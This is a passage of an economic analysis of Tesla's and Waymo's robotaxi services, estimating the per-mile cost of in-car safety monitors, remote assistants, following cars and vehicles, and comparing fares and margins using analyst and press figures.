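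The other figures in the estimate are uncertain, because Waymo doesn't publish its costs per vehicle and Live in the Future built its numbers from analysts' reports and industry benchmarks. But at $1.28 a mile, the monitor alone costs twice as much as the estimated total cost of running a Waymo, so Tesla would still be far more expensive if its cars were free. Waymo's true cost would have to be well over $1 a mile for Tesla's to be only "slightly higher".

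In the estimate, a Tesla without a monitor costs 36 cents a mile less to run than a Waymo. A monitor who cost $5.40 an hour would cancel that advantage. At $25 an hour, the car would have to average 69 mph around the clock to keep the monitor's cost down to 36 cents a mile.

These comparisons are for a car with a monitor. Tesla's cars had one for at least 64% of their paid miles in the second quarter of 2026. If that share also held for all miles, paid and unpaid, the illustrative monitor cost would bring Tesla's average cost to at least $1.35 a mile, a little over twice the estimate for Waymo. The two averages would be equal if about 22% of Tesla's miles had a monitor, and below that share Tesla would be cheaper.

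### Does the cost fall as the fleet grows?

Monitors cost the same per mile in a bigger fleet, because each added car needs its own monitors. An illustrative fleet of 12 cars would need about 34 monitors, costing $1.75 million a year. A fleet of 3,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would need more than 9,800 monitors, costing $511 million a year. The cost is $1.67 per mile in both cases.

Growth can help indirectly by keeping each car busier. With more cars and customers, the nearest car is closer to the next passenger and waits less time for a request. Waymo's average gap between trips was 28.6 minutes over the whole period Abdelhalim studied, but about 18 minutes by the end. The rise in Waymo's paid-mile share from 36% to 56% would have cut the cost of a monitor from $4.63 to $2.98 per paid mile. A new service like Tesla's in Austin could get some of the same improvement. But most of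 Waymo's gain came early, and its share has barely moved since mid-2025, though the service kept expanding. If 56% is near the limit, an illustrative monitor would still cost almost $3 per paid mile.

The monitor costs less per passenger-mile, which counts each mile once for every passenger aboard. Waymo's trips in California carried an average of 1.4 people. With that many passengers and a 60% paid-mile share, the illustrative monitor costs $1.98 per passenger-mile instead of $2.78. This doesn't help Tesla much if the passengers are traveling together, because they pay one fare.

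Tesla would gain more by pooling, or carrying separate customers who each pay for their own seat. Two parties of average size would bring the monitor's cost down to about $0.99 per passenger-mile, before allowing for detours. They would just about fit in the back of a Model Y. But Abdelhalim took the steady average of 1.4 as a sign that few people want to share a ride with strangers.

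## How many people do robotaxis need outside the car?

Black compared Tesla with rivals that have no hired person in the car, but those rivals pay people elsewhere to advise, clean, charge and rescue their cars. Waymo's remote staff probably cost it between 4 and 7 cents a mile, compared with $1.67 for the illustrative monitor, so counting them does little to weaken Black's comparison. Remote staffing matters more to how much Tesla would save by removing its monitors. If each car needed an office worker to watch it, Tesla would still be paying one worker per car.

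### Advising a car and driving it

In remote assistance, staff outside the car advise the software, which keeps driving. A Waymo that meets an unusual road closure, for example, can send a request to a pool of agents. One of them looks at the car's camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a path, which the software accepts or rejects. The agent then goes back to the pool. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates.

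A remote driver can handle only one car at a time, while an adviser may need just a few seconds for each. The cost depends more on whether the worker has to keep watching than on which controls they have, because someone who only answers requests can serve dozens of cars, but someone responsible for spotting trouble can watch very few. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argued before Tesla's Austin launch that a car is supervised if a remote worker must notice problems that the software has missed. He also asked how one person would keep track of several vehicles, and what would happen if two needed help at once.

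### The cost of a remote worker

The monitor formula needs one more term, the number of cars per worker:

remote cost per mile = hourly employment cost ÷ (cars per worker × average speed)

Suppose one worker at $25 an hour looks after 40 cars that average 15 mph. The cars cover 600 miles in that hour, so the worker costs about $0.04 a mile. With one car per worker, the cost is $1.67 a mile, the same as for a monitor sitting in the car.

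Most of the saving comes from the first few cars each worker covers. With five cars per worker, the cost falls to $0.33, 80% less than the cost of a monitor. Going from 40 cars to 80 saves only another 2 cents.

The number of cars one worker can serve depends on how much attention each car needs. If each car needs a worker for 5% of its time in service, one worker can serve at most 20 cars. In practice the limit is lower because several cars sometimes need help at once. A company can raise the limit by making requests for help rarer or shorter.

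### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. His office published their replies in one file, which opens with the trucking company Aurora's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo said it had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same number as of February 17, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

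Seventy agents for 3,000 cars is 43 cars per worker, or about 4 cents a mile in the formula. But some of those cars were charging or parked, so it is better to divide the agents' hours by the miles driven. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, they work 11,760 hours a week, and each hour supports about 340 miles of driving. At $25 an hour, they cost about 7 cents a mile, or 74 cents a ride. In the formula, that is equivalent to about 23 cars per worker.

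Waymo probably pays less than $25 an hour on average, because about half the agents work in the Philippines, through outside vendors. If an agent there cost $5 an hour (an invented figure), the average would be $15 an hour, or about 4 cents a mile. Markey objects to the overseas staff on safety and security grounds, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he wanted federal regulators to investigate the industry's remote operations. Moving all the jobs to the United States would add at most a few cents a mile to Waymo's costs.

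These estimates could be low, because Waymo's letter doesn't make clear whether the 70 include customer support agents. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that when he pressed the help button in a Waymo, a human agent answered within seconds and could tell the car to pull over.

Waymo's agents may check whether a car is clean or occupied, answer queries from the software and propose a path around an obstacle. They may not steer, brake or accelerate. A senior American team handles collisions, police and towing. It also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in its letter that staff had used this tool only in training.

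*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The report also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo did say that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen over time, and that its software resolves most of them before an agent answers.

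The February numbers are now out of date. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October and reportedly planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty.

### Cruise, Pony.ai, Baidu and Zoox

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The assistants gave the cars directions but didn't steer them. Gizmodo reported that the cars got human help as often as every four to five miles, and that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed the reporting on the company's remote operations.

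At 15 mph, a car that needs help every four to five miles needs it three or four times an hour. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have received between 45 and 75 requests an hour, and could have spent little more than a minute on each. Frequent help can therefore be inexpensive if each request takes little time.

The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. If that means 1.5 full-time employees at $25 an hour, they would add $0.89 a mile to the illustrative car's costs, more than half the cost of a monitor. Remote assistants would account for only about a tenth of that amount. Cruise had paused its driverless service by the time the story ran, and a young service with a few hundred cars probably needs more staff per car than a mature one.

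In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), the Chinese operator Pony.ai said it expected to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of 2025, up from an earlier figure of 20. It also said its newest cars were breaking even per vehicle in Guangzhou on net revenue of 299 yuan (about $42) a day. Chinese wages are much lower than the illustrative $400 a day for an American monitor, but it's hard to see how $42 a day could support a person in every car.

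Pony.ai's finance chief, quoted by Longport, considers the remote-assistance ratio and the size of the operation the two keys to running driverless cars at scale. In August 2026 the company said the ratio had "improved significantly" but gave no new number, according to its *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Baidu's service in Wuhan works differently. Smith wrote in 2025 that when a car needed help, a remote driver took over using vehicle-like controls. Sixth Tone reported that some of Baidu's safety operators sit in the car while others monitor remotely in real time. Neither account gives the ratio of remote operators to cars. If the remote operators have to watch the cars continuously, Baidu needs many more of them per car than Waymo does.

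Zoox gave Markey no staffing numbers either, though it said its American "tacticians" can't drive the cars. It tracks their workload, and if they have too much to do, it will call in more of them, shift work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available costs Zoox fares instead of wages, and the formula doesn't count lost fares.

| Cars per worker | Illustrative cost per mile | Who reported the ratio |
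|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 | Assumed: one worker watches one car |
| 5 | $0.33 | Assumed |
| 15 to 20 | $0.08 to $0.11 | Cruise, 2023 |
| 23 | $0.07 | Waymo, estimated from weekly miles, February 2026 |
| 30 | $0.06 | Pony.ai, target for the end of 2025 |
| 43 | $0.04 | Waymo, counting its whole fleet, February 2026 |

All the rows use $25 an hour and 15 mph, so they compare staffing ratios and not the companies' actual wage bills.

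### Depots and roadside crews

In its letter, Waymo described the remote agents who advise its cars as a small portion of the staff behind its fleet, which also includes mechanics, electricians, security guards, facilities managers and the "service specialists" who get cars ready for passengers. Waymo also employs professional drivers to test its technology.

Many of these workers are contractors. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed one from Waymo's San Francisco depots, whose main task was to manage zones of a parking lot. The work also includes cleaning up feces. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, attributed some of the mess to the lack of a driver to deter bad behavior. If that's right, removing a safety monitor slightly increases cleaning costs.

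By the same formula, one depot worker on duty for every ten cars in service would cost about 17 cents a mile, more than twice the estimate for Waymo's remote agents. The ratio is an assumption, since none of the companies gave Markey a figure. Better organization can reduce this cost. Pony.ai said in August that its cars share ordinary parking lots with human drivers and find open charging spots themselves, so a small ground team can look after a large fleet.

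Depot labor barely affects Black's argument, though, because a Tesla with a monitor also needs charging, cleaning and repairs. A monitor could plug in the car or wipe down a seat between rides, but that would be an expensive way to get those jobs done.

The need for roadside crews depends more on whether the car has a monitor. When an empty car gets stuck and advice doesn't help, someone has to drive it away, either in person or remotely. Suppose a field worker needs an hour to reach and move the car, while a remote driver needs five minutes. At $25 an hour, the field worker costs $25 and the remote driver about $2. The remote driver also clears the road sooner. Tesla wrote to Markey that remote control lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field representative.

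### What Tesla has disclosed

Tesla's public statements about remote driving are hard to reconcile. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Moravy was talking about security and may have meant access by hackers. But Tesla employees had already crashed two robotaxis while driving them remotely.

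On March 26 Tesla told Markey that its operators can take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also nudge it forward or backward, change its route, unlock its doors and restart its systems. Tesla said that operators wait for requests from cars or riders and connect only when its software assigns them a case, so by its account they don't watch the cars continuously.

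Federal crash reports confirm that remote operators have driven the cars. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin failed to move forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another Austin monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove the car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Tesla's report to NHTSA (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* noted that neither car had passengers.

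The third crash happened in Houston in May. A remote operator helping a Model Y out of a dead-end street drove it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reported that this was the first time Tesla had listed the driver as "remote" in an NHTSA filing.

By November the total was five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in the newsletter Motorhead (2026). In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Motorhead found no description of a remote worker driving at the time of a crash, which fits with what those companies told Markey.

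We can't infer from five crashes how often Tesla's staff drive remotely, because successful rescues don't produce crash reports. We also can't infer how many workers Tesla needs. Both Austin cars had monitors aboard, so Tesla was paying for a monitor and a remote operator on the same rides. Since it already had a remote center before it removed the monitors, the only added cost of removing them is any extra remote work their absence creates.

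Tesla hasn't disclosed how many remote operators it has. It runs centers in Austin and Palo Alto, and the Palo Alto center backs up the Austin service. If each center had at least two people on duty, so that one could take a break, there would have been no more than ten cars per worker for the 40 cars Black counted in July. The workers would have cost at least 17 cents a mile. The staffing level is a guess, but any small fleet has the same problem, since a center needs someone on duty even when few cars are out. The operators' cost per mile should fall as the fleet grows, unlike the cost per mile of a monitor in each car.

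### What a following car costs

A following car, like those seen in Austin in early 2026, is the most expensive way to get the monitor out of the robotaxi. Its driver costs $1.67 a mile, the same as a monitor, and the car itself adds about $0.28, based on Live in the Future's estimate for a Tesla without a monitor. The total is $1.95 a mile.

The person driving the second car also has to watch the road. If Tesla put a separate monitor beside the driver, the cost would rise to $3.61 a mile.

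| Who watches or helps the robotaxi | Added cost per mile |
|---|---|
| Monitor in the robotaxi | $1.67 |
| Remote worker watching one car | $1.67 |
| Following car with a driver | $1.95 |
| Following car with a driver and a monitor | $3.61 |
| Remote worker helping 10 cars | $0.17 |
| Remote worker helping 40 cars | $0.04 |

Tesla could call the ride unsupervised in every row except the first. A following car may be worth paying for during a short test, because Tesla learns how the robotaxi behaves with nobody in the front seat. But using following cars to run a taxi service makes Black's cost problem worse.

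### When does removing the monitor save money?

Tesla saves money when the people who take over the monitor's work can each serve more than one car. At two cars per worker it saves half the monitor's cost, and at ten it saves 90%. It saves nothing if each car needs its own full-time remote worker, and it loses money if a second car has to follow each robotaxi.

Tesla says its operators wait for requests, which implies a large saving. Confirming this would take a staffing figure, but Tesla's mileage in October offers some support. In its best week, Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin. At 15 mph, that is 29,200 hours of driving, so watching every car one-to-one would have required about 730 full-time employees. With ten cars per worker, it would have required 73. Tesla's mileage also rose 30% from the week before, and a company would struggle to hire and train remote watchers that fast. By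 then, Tesla was probably saving most of what its Austin monitors had cost.

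## Can Tesla's cheaper cars make up for the monitor?

Tesla's cars cost far less than Waymo's, which is the best reply to Black, but the savings don't cover the cost of a monitor. Over a car's working life, the savings are between 8 and 28 cents a mile, or up to 56 cents if the cars wear out early, while the illustrative monitor costs $1.67 a mile. Even with cheaper maintenance and insurance, Tesla doesn't save enough to pay for the monitor. Without a monitor, the same savings make Tesla cheaper than Waymo.

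### What the cars cost

According to Shaikh (2026), in *Gary Black Thinks Waymo's Ojai, Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Can Compete With Tesla*, Black put Waymo's new Ojai minivan, which the Chinese carmaker Geely builds, at $75,000 delivered in March 2026. He put the older Jaguar at $150,000 to $200,000 and a Hyundai Ioniq 5 equipped as a robotaxi at over $50,000.

Live in the Future estimates that a Model Y costs about $35,000 to build and needs no extra sensors to work as a robotaxi. The Cybercab's target price is $30,000. Bank of America's figure for Tesla's car is slightly higher, at $40,000, compared with $150,000 for Waymo's, according to Rallies' *Bank of America Sets $460 Target, Predicts Tesla Robotaxis in Seven Cities*. Morgan Stanley put Waymo's existing cars at more than $120,000 and its next ones at $85,000, according to AV Market Strategist's *Waymo 27% Market Share, Tesla Loses $152B, Plus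 $1.2B SPAC*.

| Car | Cost per car | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Cybercab | $30,000 | Tesla's target price |
| Tesla Model Y | $35,000 | Live in the Future |
| Tesla Model Y | $40,000 | Bank of America, via Rallies |
| Waymo Ioniq 5 | over $50,000 | Black, via Shaikh |
| Waymo Ojai | $75,000 | Black, via Shaikh |
| Waymo's next cars | $85,000 | Morgan Stanley, via AV Market Strategist |
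| Waymo's existing cars | over $120,000 | Morgan Stanley, via AV Market Strategist |
| Waymo Jaguar | $150,000 to $200,000 | Black, via Shaikh |

Tesla's accounts support the $35,000. In the third quarter of 2026, its car business took in $20.56 billion, including $113 million from regulatory credits, and had a gross margin of 18.1% without those credits, as 苏 reported. Its costs were therefore about $16.7 billion for 486,532 deliveries, or roughly $34,400 a car. Nearly all of those cars were Model 3s and Model Ys, and the Model 3 is cheaper, so a Model Y probably costs Tesla slightly more than the average.

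Waymo doesn't disclose what its cars cost, so the same check isn't possible for them. It Can Think's *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* estimated the cost of an Ojai from its parts, found other estimates online but "nothing really official", and warned that tariffs could add a lot. The Cybercab figure is also uncertain, because it is a target and the first cars off a production line usually cost more than later ones.

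Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025) cites an estimate of $400 for a Tesla's sensors and $12,700 for a Waymo Jaguar's. That difference would explain less than a tenth of the cost gap between the two cars, though Tesla's supporters often credit the savings to its decision to use only cameras. Sherwood News' *Robotaxis are the new millennial lifestyle subsidy* describes a $75,000 Jaguar with another $120,000 of lidar and other gear. If both sources are right, most of that $120,000 pays for computers and for converting luxury cars in small numbers. Waymo can cut those costs without giving up lidar, and it seems to be doing so already with the Ojai.

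### From a price gap to a cost per mile

To compare a car's price with a monitor's wage, divide the price difference by the miles the cars drive before they wear out:

saving per mile = difference in price ÷ lifetime miles

An Ojai costs $40,000 more than a $35,000 Model Y, and a Jaguar costs $140,000 more at the middle of Black's range. If a monitor costs an illustrative $400 a day, Tesla's savings per car would pay for 100 days of monitoring compared with the Ojai and 350 days compared with the Jaguar.

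| Extra cost of the rival's car | Over 500,000 miles | Over 250,000 miles | Days of monitoring it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (Ojai) | $0.08 a mile | $0.16 a mile | 100 |
| $140,000 (Jaguar) | $0.28 a mile | $0.56 a mile | 350 |
| $833,000 | $1.67 a mile | $3.33 a mile | 2,083 |

Even if the rival uses the Jaguar, the cost of the monitor would use up Tesla's savings on the car within a year. The rival's car would have to cost about $833,000 more than Tesla's to offset the monitor's cost over 500,000 miles.

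The 500,000-mile life comes from Live in the Future, which calls it standard for fleet analysis but unproven for purpose-built robotaxis. The illustrative car would take 5.7 years to drive that far. A shorter life would increase the cheaper car's advantage per mile, but only if both cars wear out equally fast. If a Model Y lasted 250,000 miles and an Ojai lasted 500,000, they would cost 14 and 15 cents a mile respectively, and Tesla's advantage would almost disappear.

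In March, an X user named Randy Kirk raised a version of this objection, asking Black how a $65,000 Waymo could compete with a $16,000 Tesla. Black answered that Waymo already competed while using a $150,000 car, through "better marketing and better execution". He could have pointed out that the $49,000 gap comes to about 10 cents a mile over 500,000 miles, which a customer would barely notice in the fare.

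### Maintenance, insurance, charging and cleaning

The price of the car accounts for only part of Tesla's estimated advantage. Of the 36 cents a mile between a Waymo and a Tesla without a monitor in Live in the Future's comparison, the vehicle accounts for 13. The rest comes from three other lines:

| Cost per mile | Waymo | Tesla without a monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.20 | $0.07 | $0.13 |
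| Maintenance | $0.17 | $0.06 | $0.11 |
| Insurance | $0.17 | $0.11 | $0.06 |
| Remote staff | $0.06 | $0.00 | $0.06 |
| Electricity | $0.04 | $0.04 | $0.00 |
| Total | $0.64 | $0.28 | $0.36 |

Some of these savings are doubtful. Tesla employs remote staff, so the table's zero for them is wrong. The insurance saving rests on Tesla's long record as a consumer car, but an insurer of robotaxis cares about how the software drives with nobody watching, and Tesla has far fewer of those miles than Waymo. The table also leaves out cleaning.

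The same blog's *Tesla Has 30 Robotaxis. Waymo Has 3,000* includes cleaning and gives annual costs per car of $27,075 for a Model Y, $45,692 for an Ojai and $65,442 for a Jaguar. It assumes that each car lasts four years and drives 120 miles a day, half as far as in the other comparison. At 43,800 miles a year, the costs are $0.62, $1.04 and $1.49 a mile. The Tesla figure is more than twice the one in the blog's other article. Insurance is $8,000 a year for every car, or 18 cents a mile, and charging is again about 4 cents a mile. Operations and cleaning cost $3,000 a year for the Tesla and $5,000 for either Waymo, though it isn't obvious why a Tesla would cost less to clean.

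Excluding depreciation, Tesla saves 11 to 23 cents a mile on these items across the two articles. Adding the 8 to 28 cents a mile it saves on the car itself over 500,000 miles brings the total to 19 to 51 cents.

Tesla could also save on mapping. Waymo maps each new city using cars with safety drivers, which can take months, while Tesla says its software doesn't need such maps. In *Here at Last*, a Boston Consulting Group study, Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) estimate that starting service in an American city costs $15 million to $30 million, most of it for software, connectivity and mapping. For 300 cars running on the illustrative schedule for five years, that is 11 to 23 cents a mile. Tesla must pay some of these costs too, but even if it paid none, its total savings would be at most 74 cents a mile, less than half the cost of the monitor.

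### What the banks' models show

Morgan Stanley gives Tesla a larger advantage, estimating that a mile costs Waymo $1.36 and Tesla $0.74, according to Sherwood News. Those figures cover depreciation, cleaning, maintenance, charging, insurance, parking and "mobile operators", which probably means remote staff. They leave out Tesla's monitors, who are paid roughly $30 an hour, according to Sherwood News. Andrew Percoco, one of the analysts, said the bank wanted to show costs once the services were truly autonomous and didn't expect Tesla to expand with someone in the front seat.

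Morgan Stanley's figure of $0.74 a mile for a Tesla excludes a monitor, but it happens to match Live in the Future's uncorrected figure for a Tesla with one. A reader who confused the two might think Morgan Stanley estimates that a Tesla with a monitor costs about half as much to run as a Waymo. Adding the illustrative monitor to Morgan Stanley's figure brings Tesla to $2.41 a mile, 1.8 times the cost of a Waymo. With a monitor at $30 an hour, a Tesla would cost twice as much as a Waymo.

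| Estimate | Waymo | Tesla without a monitor | Tesla with a $1.67 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in the Future, 240 miles a day | $0.64 | $0.28 | $1.95 |
| Live in the Future, 120 miles a day, Ojai | $1.04 | $0.62 | $2.29 |
| Live in the Future, 120 miles a day, Jaguar | $1.49 | $0.62 | $2.29 |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | $1.43 | $0.81 | $2.48 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | $1.36 | $0.74 | $2.41 |

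In every row, Tesla's cost without a monitor is lower than Waymo's, and its cost with one is 1.5 to 3 times Waymo's. "Far higher" describes the upper end well but slightly overstates the lower end, where Waymo's car is an expensive Jaguar that sits idle for much of the day.

These ratios are for a car with a monitor aboard. Morgan Stanley's 62-cent gap between Waymo's and Tesla's costs per mile would cover monitors on about 37% of Tesla's miles. In the second quarter, at least 64% of Tesla's miles had a monitor. At that share, Tesla's average cost would be at least $1.81 a mile, a third more than Waymo's.

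Waymo's new cars shrink Tesla's cost advantage. Morgan Stanley's December estimates, carried by Webull, put the operating cost of the vehicles Waymo planned to deploy in 2026 at $0.99 to $1.08 a mile, compared with $0.81 for Tesla. The difference of 18 to 27 cents a mile would pay for monitors on only 11% to 16% of Tesla's miles. Molla reports in *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032* that the bank expects Waymo's average cost to reach $0.99 a mile by 2028.

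Insurance is the least certain large cost. Morgan Stanley's Percoco and Hsiao said on the bank's podcast in August 2026 that it costs about 30 cents a mile, and they named insurance and utilization (how busy the cars are) as the two biggest influences on profit. Their insurance figure alone is higher than Live in the Future's estimate of $0.28 a mile for the entire cost of running a Tesla, so that estimate is probably too low. Raising it wouldn't improve the economics of a Tesla with a monitor.

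### Estimates that don't compare Tesla with Waymo

Academic estimates fall within the range of the banks' figures. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) assumes an operating cost of $0.60 a kilometer, or $0.97 a mile, and also tests other values. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (2019) collected older estimates of about $1.00 a mile for shared self-driving cars and $0.75 to $1.00 for electric ones. It also described a more cautious study, which found shared cars only slightly cheaper than private ones because they cost more to buy and clean. All these estimates are for automated fleets, so they presumably exclude the cost of a monitor.

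Boston Consulting Group's estimates are much higher. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that robotaxis initially cost $5 to $10 a kilometer, or about $8 to $16 a mile, and expect this to fall to $0.80 a kilometer ($1.29 a mile) in the United States by 2035. Their 2035 forecast is close to what Morgan Stanley thinks Waymo already spends. The article doesn't itemize the costs or say whether they include safety drivers. But it says an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably in 10 to 15 cities, to break even, so its figures appear to include large fixed costs that a small fleet spreads over few miles.

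If a mile costs $8, the monitor's $1.67 is a fairly small part of it, and Black picked the wrong cost to worry about. But that wouldn't make Tesla cheaper than Waymo. Tesla's fleet was much smaller when he made the argument, so it had fewer miles to spread costs over, such as a depot or a local support team.

### What passengers pay

Tesla charges the lowest fares of the four main services in the San Francisco Bay Area. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, simulated a total of more than 94,000 ride requests across the four services between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber*. The averages below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) and the medians from Obi (2026).

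| Service | Average fare | Median fare |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | $7.39 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 |
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 |

Tesla charged an average of $1.99 a kilometer, or $3.20 a mile. Axios reported that this was about a third of what the other three charged, which would put each of them near $9.60 a mile. Obi's release says only "less than half". Tesla also didn't raise prices when demand was high, so it had no higher fares at busy times to help pay its drivers.

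Obi gave Sherwood News newer figures of $4.35 a mile for Tesla and $9.58 for Waymo, without a sample size. The Tesla figure is consistent with the earlier survey, because Obi found that Tesla's price per mile was 34% higher in April than at the end of 2025.

The Waymo number is too high to use as the revenue from a typical mile. At $9.58 a mile, an average California ride of about 3.6 miles would cost about $34, well above Waymo's average fare in the survey. Short rides probably explain the difference, since a minimum fare raises their price per mile. Longer trips cost much less per mile. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026) found Uber fares of $1.92 to $3.90 a mile on Los Angeles airport trips of about 15 to 35 miles.

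Estimated revenue gives a better figure for what Waymo takes in per mile. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts Waymo's annual revenue at $355 million as of February 2026, when Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week. That is $13.65 a ride, or about $3.80 a mile for a 3.6-mile ride.

Tesla was charging $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin in the summer of 2026, according to Live in the Future. A 3.6-mile ride costs $8.04 at that rate, or $2.23 a mile, and a ten-mile ride costs $1.70 a mile.

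### What Tesla keeps from a ride

Contribution margin is the revenue from a mile minus the cost of driving it. It is easier to work out over a whole ride, including the empty miles. A typical Waymo ride in California covers 3.6 miles with a passenger and 2.8 miles empty, for a total of 6.4. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $0.74 a mile, those 6.4 miles cost Tesla $4.74. At 15 mph the driving takes 26 minutes, and the illustrative monitor adds $10.67 to the cost.

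| Fare for the ride | Left without a monitor | Left with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $8.04 (Austin tariff) | $3.30 | −$7.37 |
| $8.17 (Tesla's Bay Area average, winter) | $3.43 | −$7.24 |
| $10.95 (the same, raised by 34%) | $6.21 | −$4.46 |
| $15.47 (Lyft's Bay Area average) | $10.73 | $0.06 |

With a monitor, Tesla would have to charge about as much as Lyft to cover its costs, which is plausible because both services would be paying a person to sit in each car. Tesla was therefore almost certainly subsidizing its Bay Area rides, as Axios suspected. Pay there is higher than the illustrative $25 an hour, so the losses were probably larger than those in the table.

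The table also assumes a very busy car that gives more than two rides an hour, but Black's July figures imply about 14 rides per car per day. At that rate, a monitor for a 16-hour day costs $28.57 a ride, and each Austin ride would lose about $25. Some of Morgan Stanley's costs, such as parking, don't depend on how far the car drives, so a strict contribution margin would be slightly better than these figures. If the bank's $0.74 applies only to paid miles, the $7.37 loss in the first row becomes $5.29.

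Live in the Future's annual figures support the same conclusion. It estimates that a Tesla giving 24 rides a day at $10 each would earn $87,600 a year and keep $60,525 after operating costs. Monitors for a 16-hour day would cost $146,000 a year, so the car would lose about $85,000. The article also cites a Bank of America break-even point of $1.53 a mile for a $45,000 car. Austin fares bring in $2.23 per paid mile but only about $1.26 per mile driven, so whether Tesla would break even without a monitor depends on whether the bank counted only paid miles or all miles driven.

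Waymo comes out ahead on the same calculation. Driving 6.4 miles at $1.36 a mile costs it $8.70, which leaves $4.95 from an average fare of $13.65, a margin of 36%. At its average San Francisco fare of $19.69, the margin is 56%. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* estimates a margin of about 63% for that city. Live in the Future's estimate that Waymo's cost is $2.36 a mile is much too high, because it assumes that every mile, including empty ones, earns a $3.00 fare.

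Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) gives a less optimistic forecast for the industry as a whole. It predicts that operating costs will fall by about 20% over three years, and that by 2028 the industry will break even and a typical robotaxi will earn roughly 10% on each ride. The forecast covers many operators, some with far emptier cars than Waymo's, and it may include costs that a contribution margin leaves out.

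### Losses in the companies' accounts

Waymo can make money on a ride and still lose heavily overall. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within its Other Bets segment, which also includes the life sciences company Verily. In the third quarter of 2025, the segment lost $1.43 billion on revenue of $344 million, according to Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*. The segment's revenue was $411 million in the first quarter of 2026. If Sacra is right, Waymo was bringing in about $89 million a quarter by then, so most of the segment's revenue came from elsewhere.

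Running the cars can explain only a small part of a loss that size. Lambert reported that Waymo drove 50.7 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026. At $1.36 a mile, those miles would have cost $69 million, about a twentieth of the segment's loss nine months earlier, when Waymo was smaller. Most of the loss must have come from research, expansion and the other businesses.

Live in the Future estimated Waymo's accumulated spending at about $250 for every ride it has given. As the article acknowledges, most of that money is already spent, and the figure falls with every ride even if the service doesn't change. The estimate is a reason to doubt that Waymo has been a good investment so far, but it is irrelevant to whether a monitor makes a Tesla more expensive to run.

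Tesla's accounts are even less informative about its robotaxis. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reported company revenue of $28.05 billion and a 56% fall in operating income, as Tesla spent more on AI and its Optimus humanoid robot. Research and development spending rose 69% to $2.76 billion. Tesla drove about 1.75 million miles without a monitor that quarter. Those miles would have cost $1.3 million at $0.74 a mile, far too little to show up in the company's results.

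The monitors were a small expense for Tesla as well. In the second quarter, its cars drove at least 450,000 paid miles with a worker aboard, or about 800,000 including miles without a paying rider. The illustrative monitor would have cost $1.3 million for all 800,000 miles. Tesla ended September with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. But monitors for a fleet the size of Waymo's, at $511 million a year, would have taken about 18% of Tesla's third-quarter operating profit.

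## Is a car autonomous if its safety driver never intervenes?

A car can count as autonomous with a safety driver aboard, and this depends little on whether the driver intervenes, because the industry's usual standard classifies a car by what its makers designed it to do. A record free of interventions helps show whether the company can safely remove the driver, but in the summer of 2026 Tesla's record was too short to determine that.

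### What the SAE levels measure

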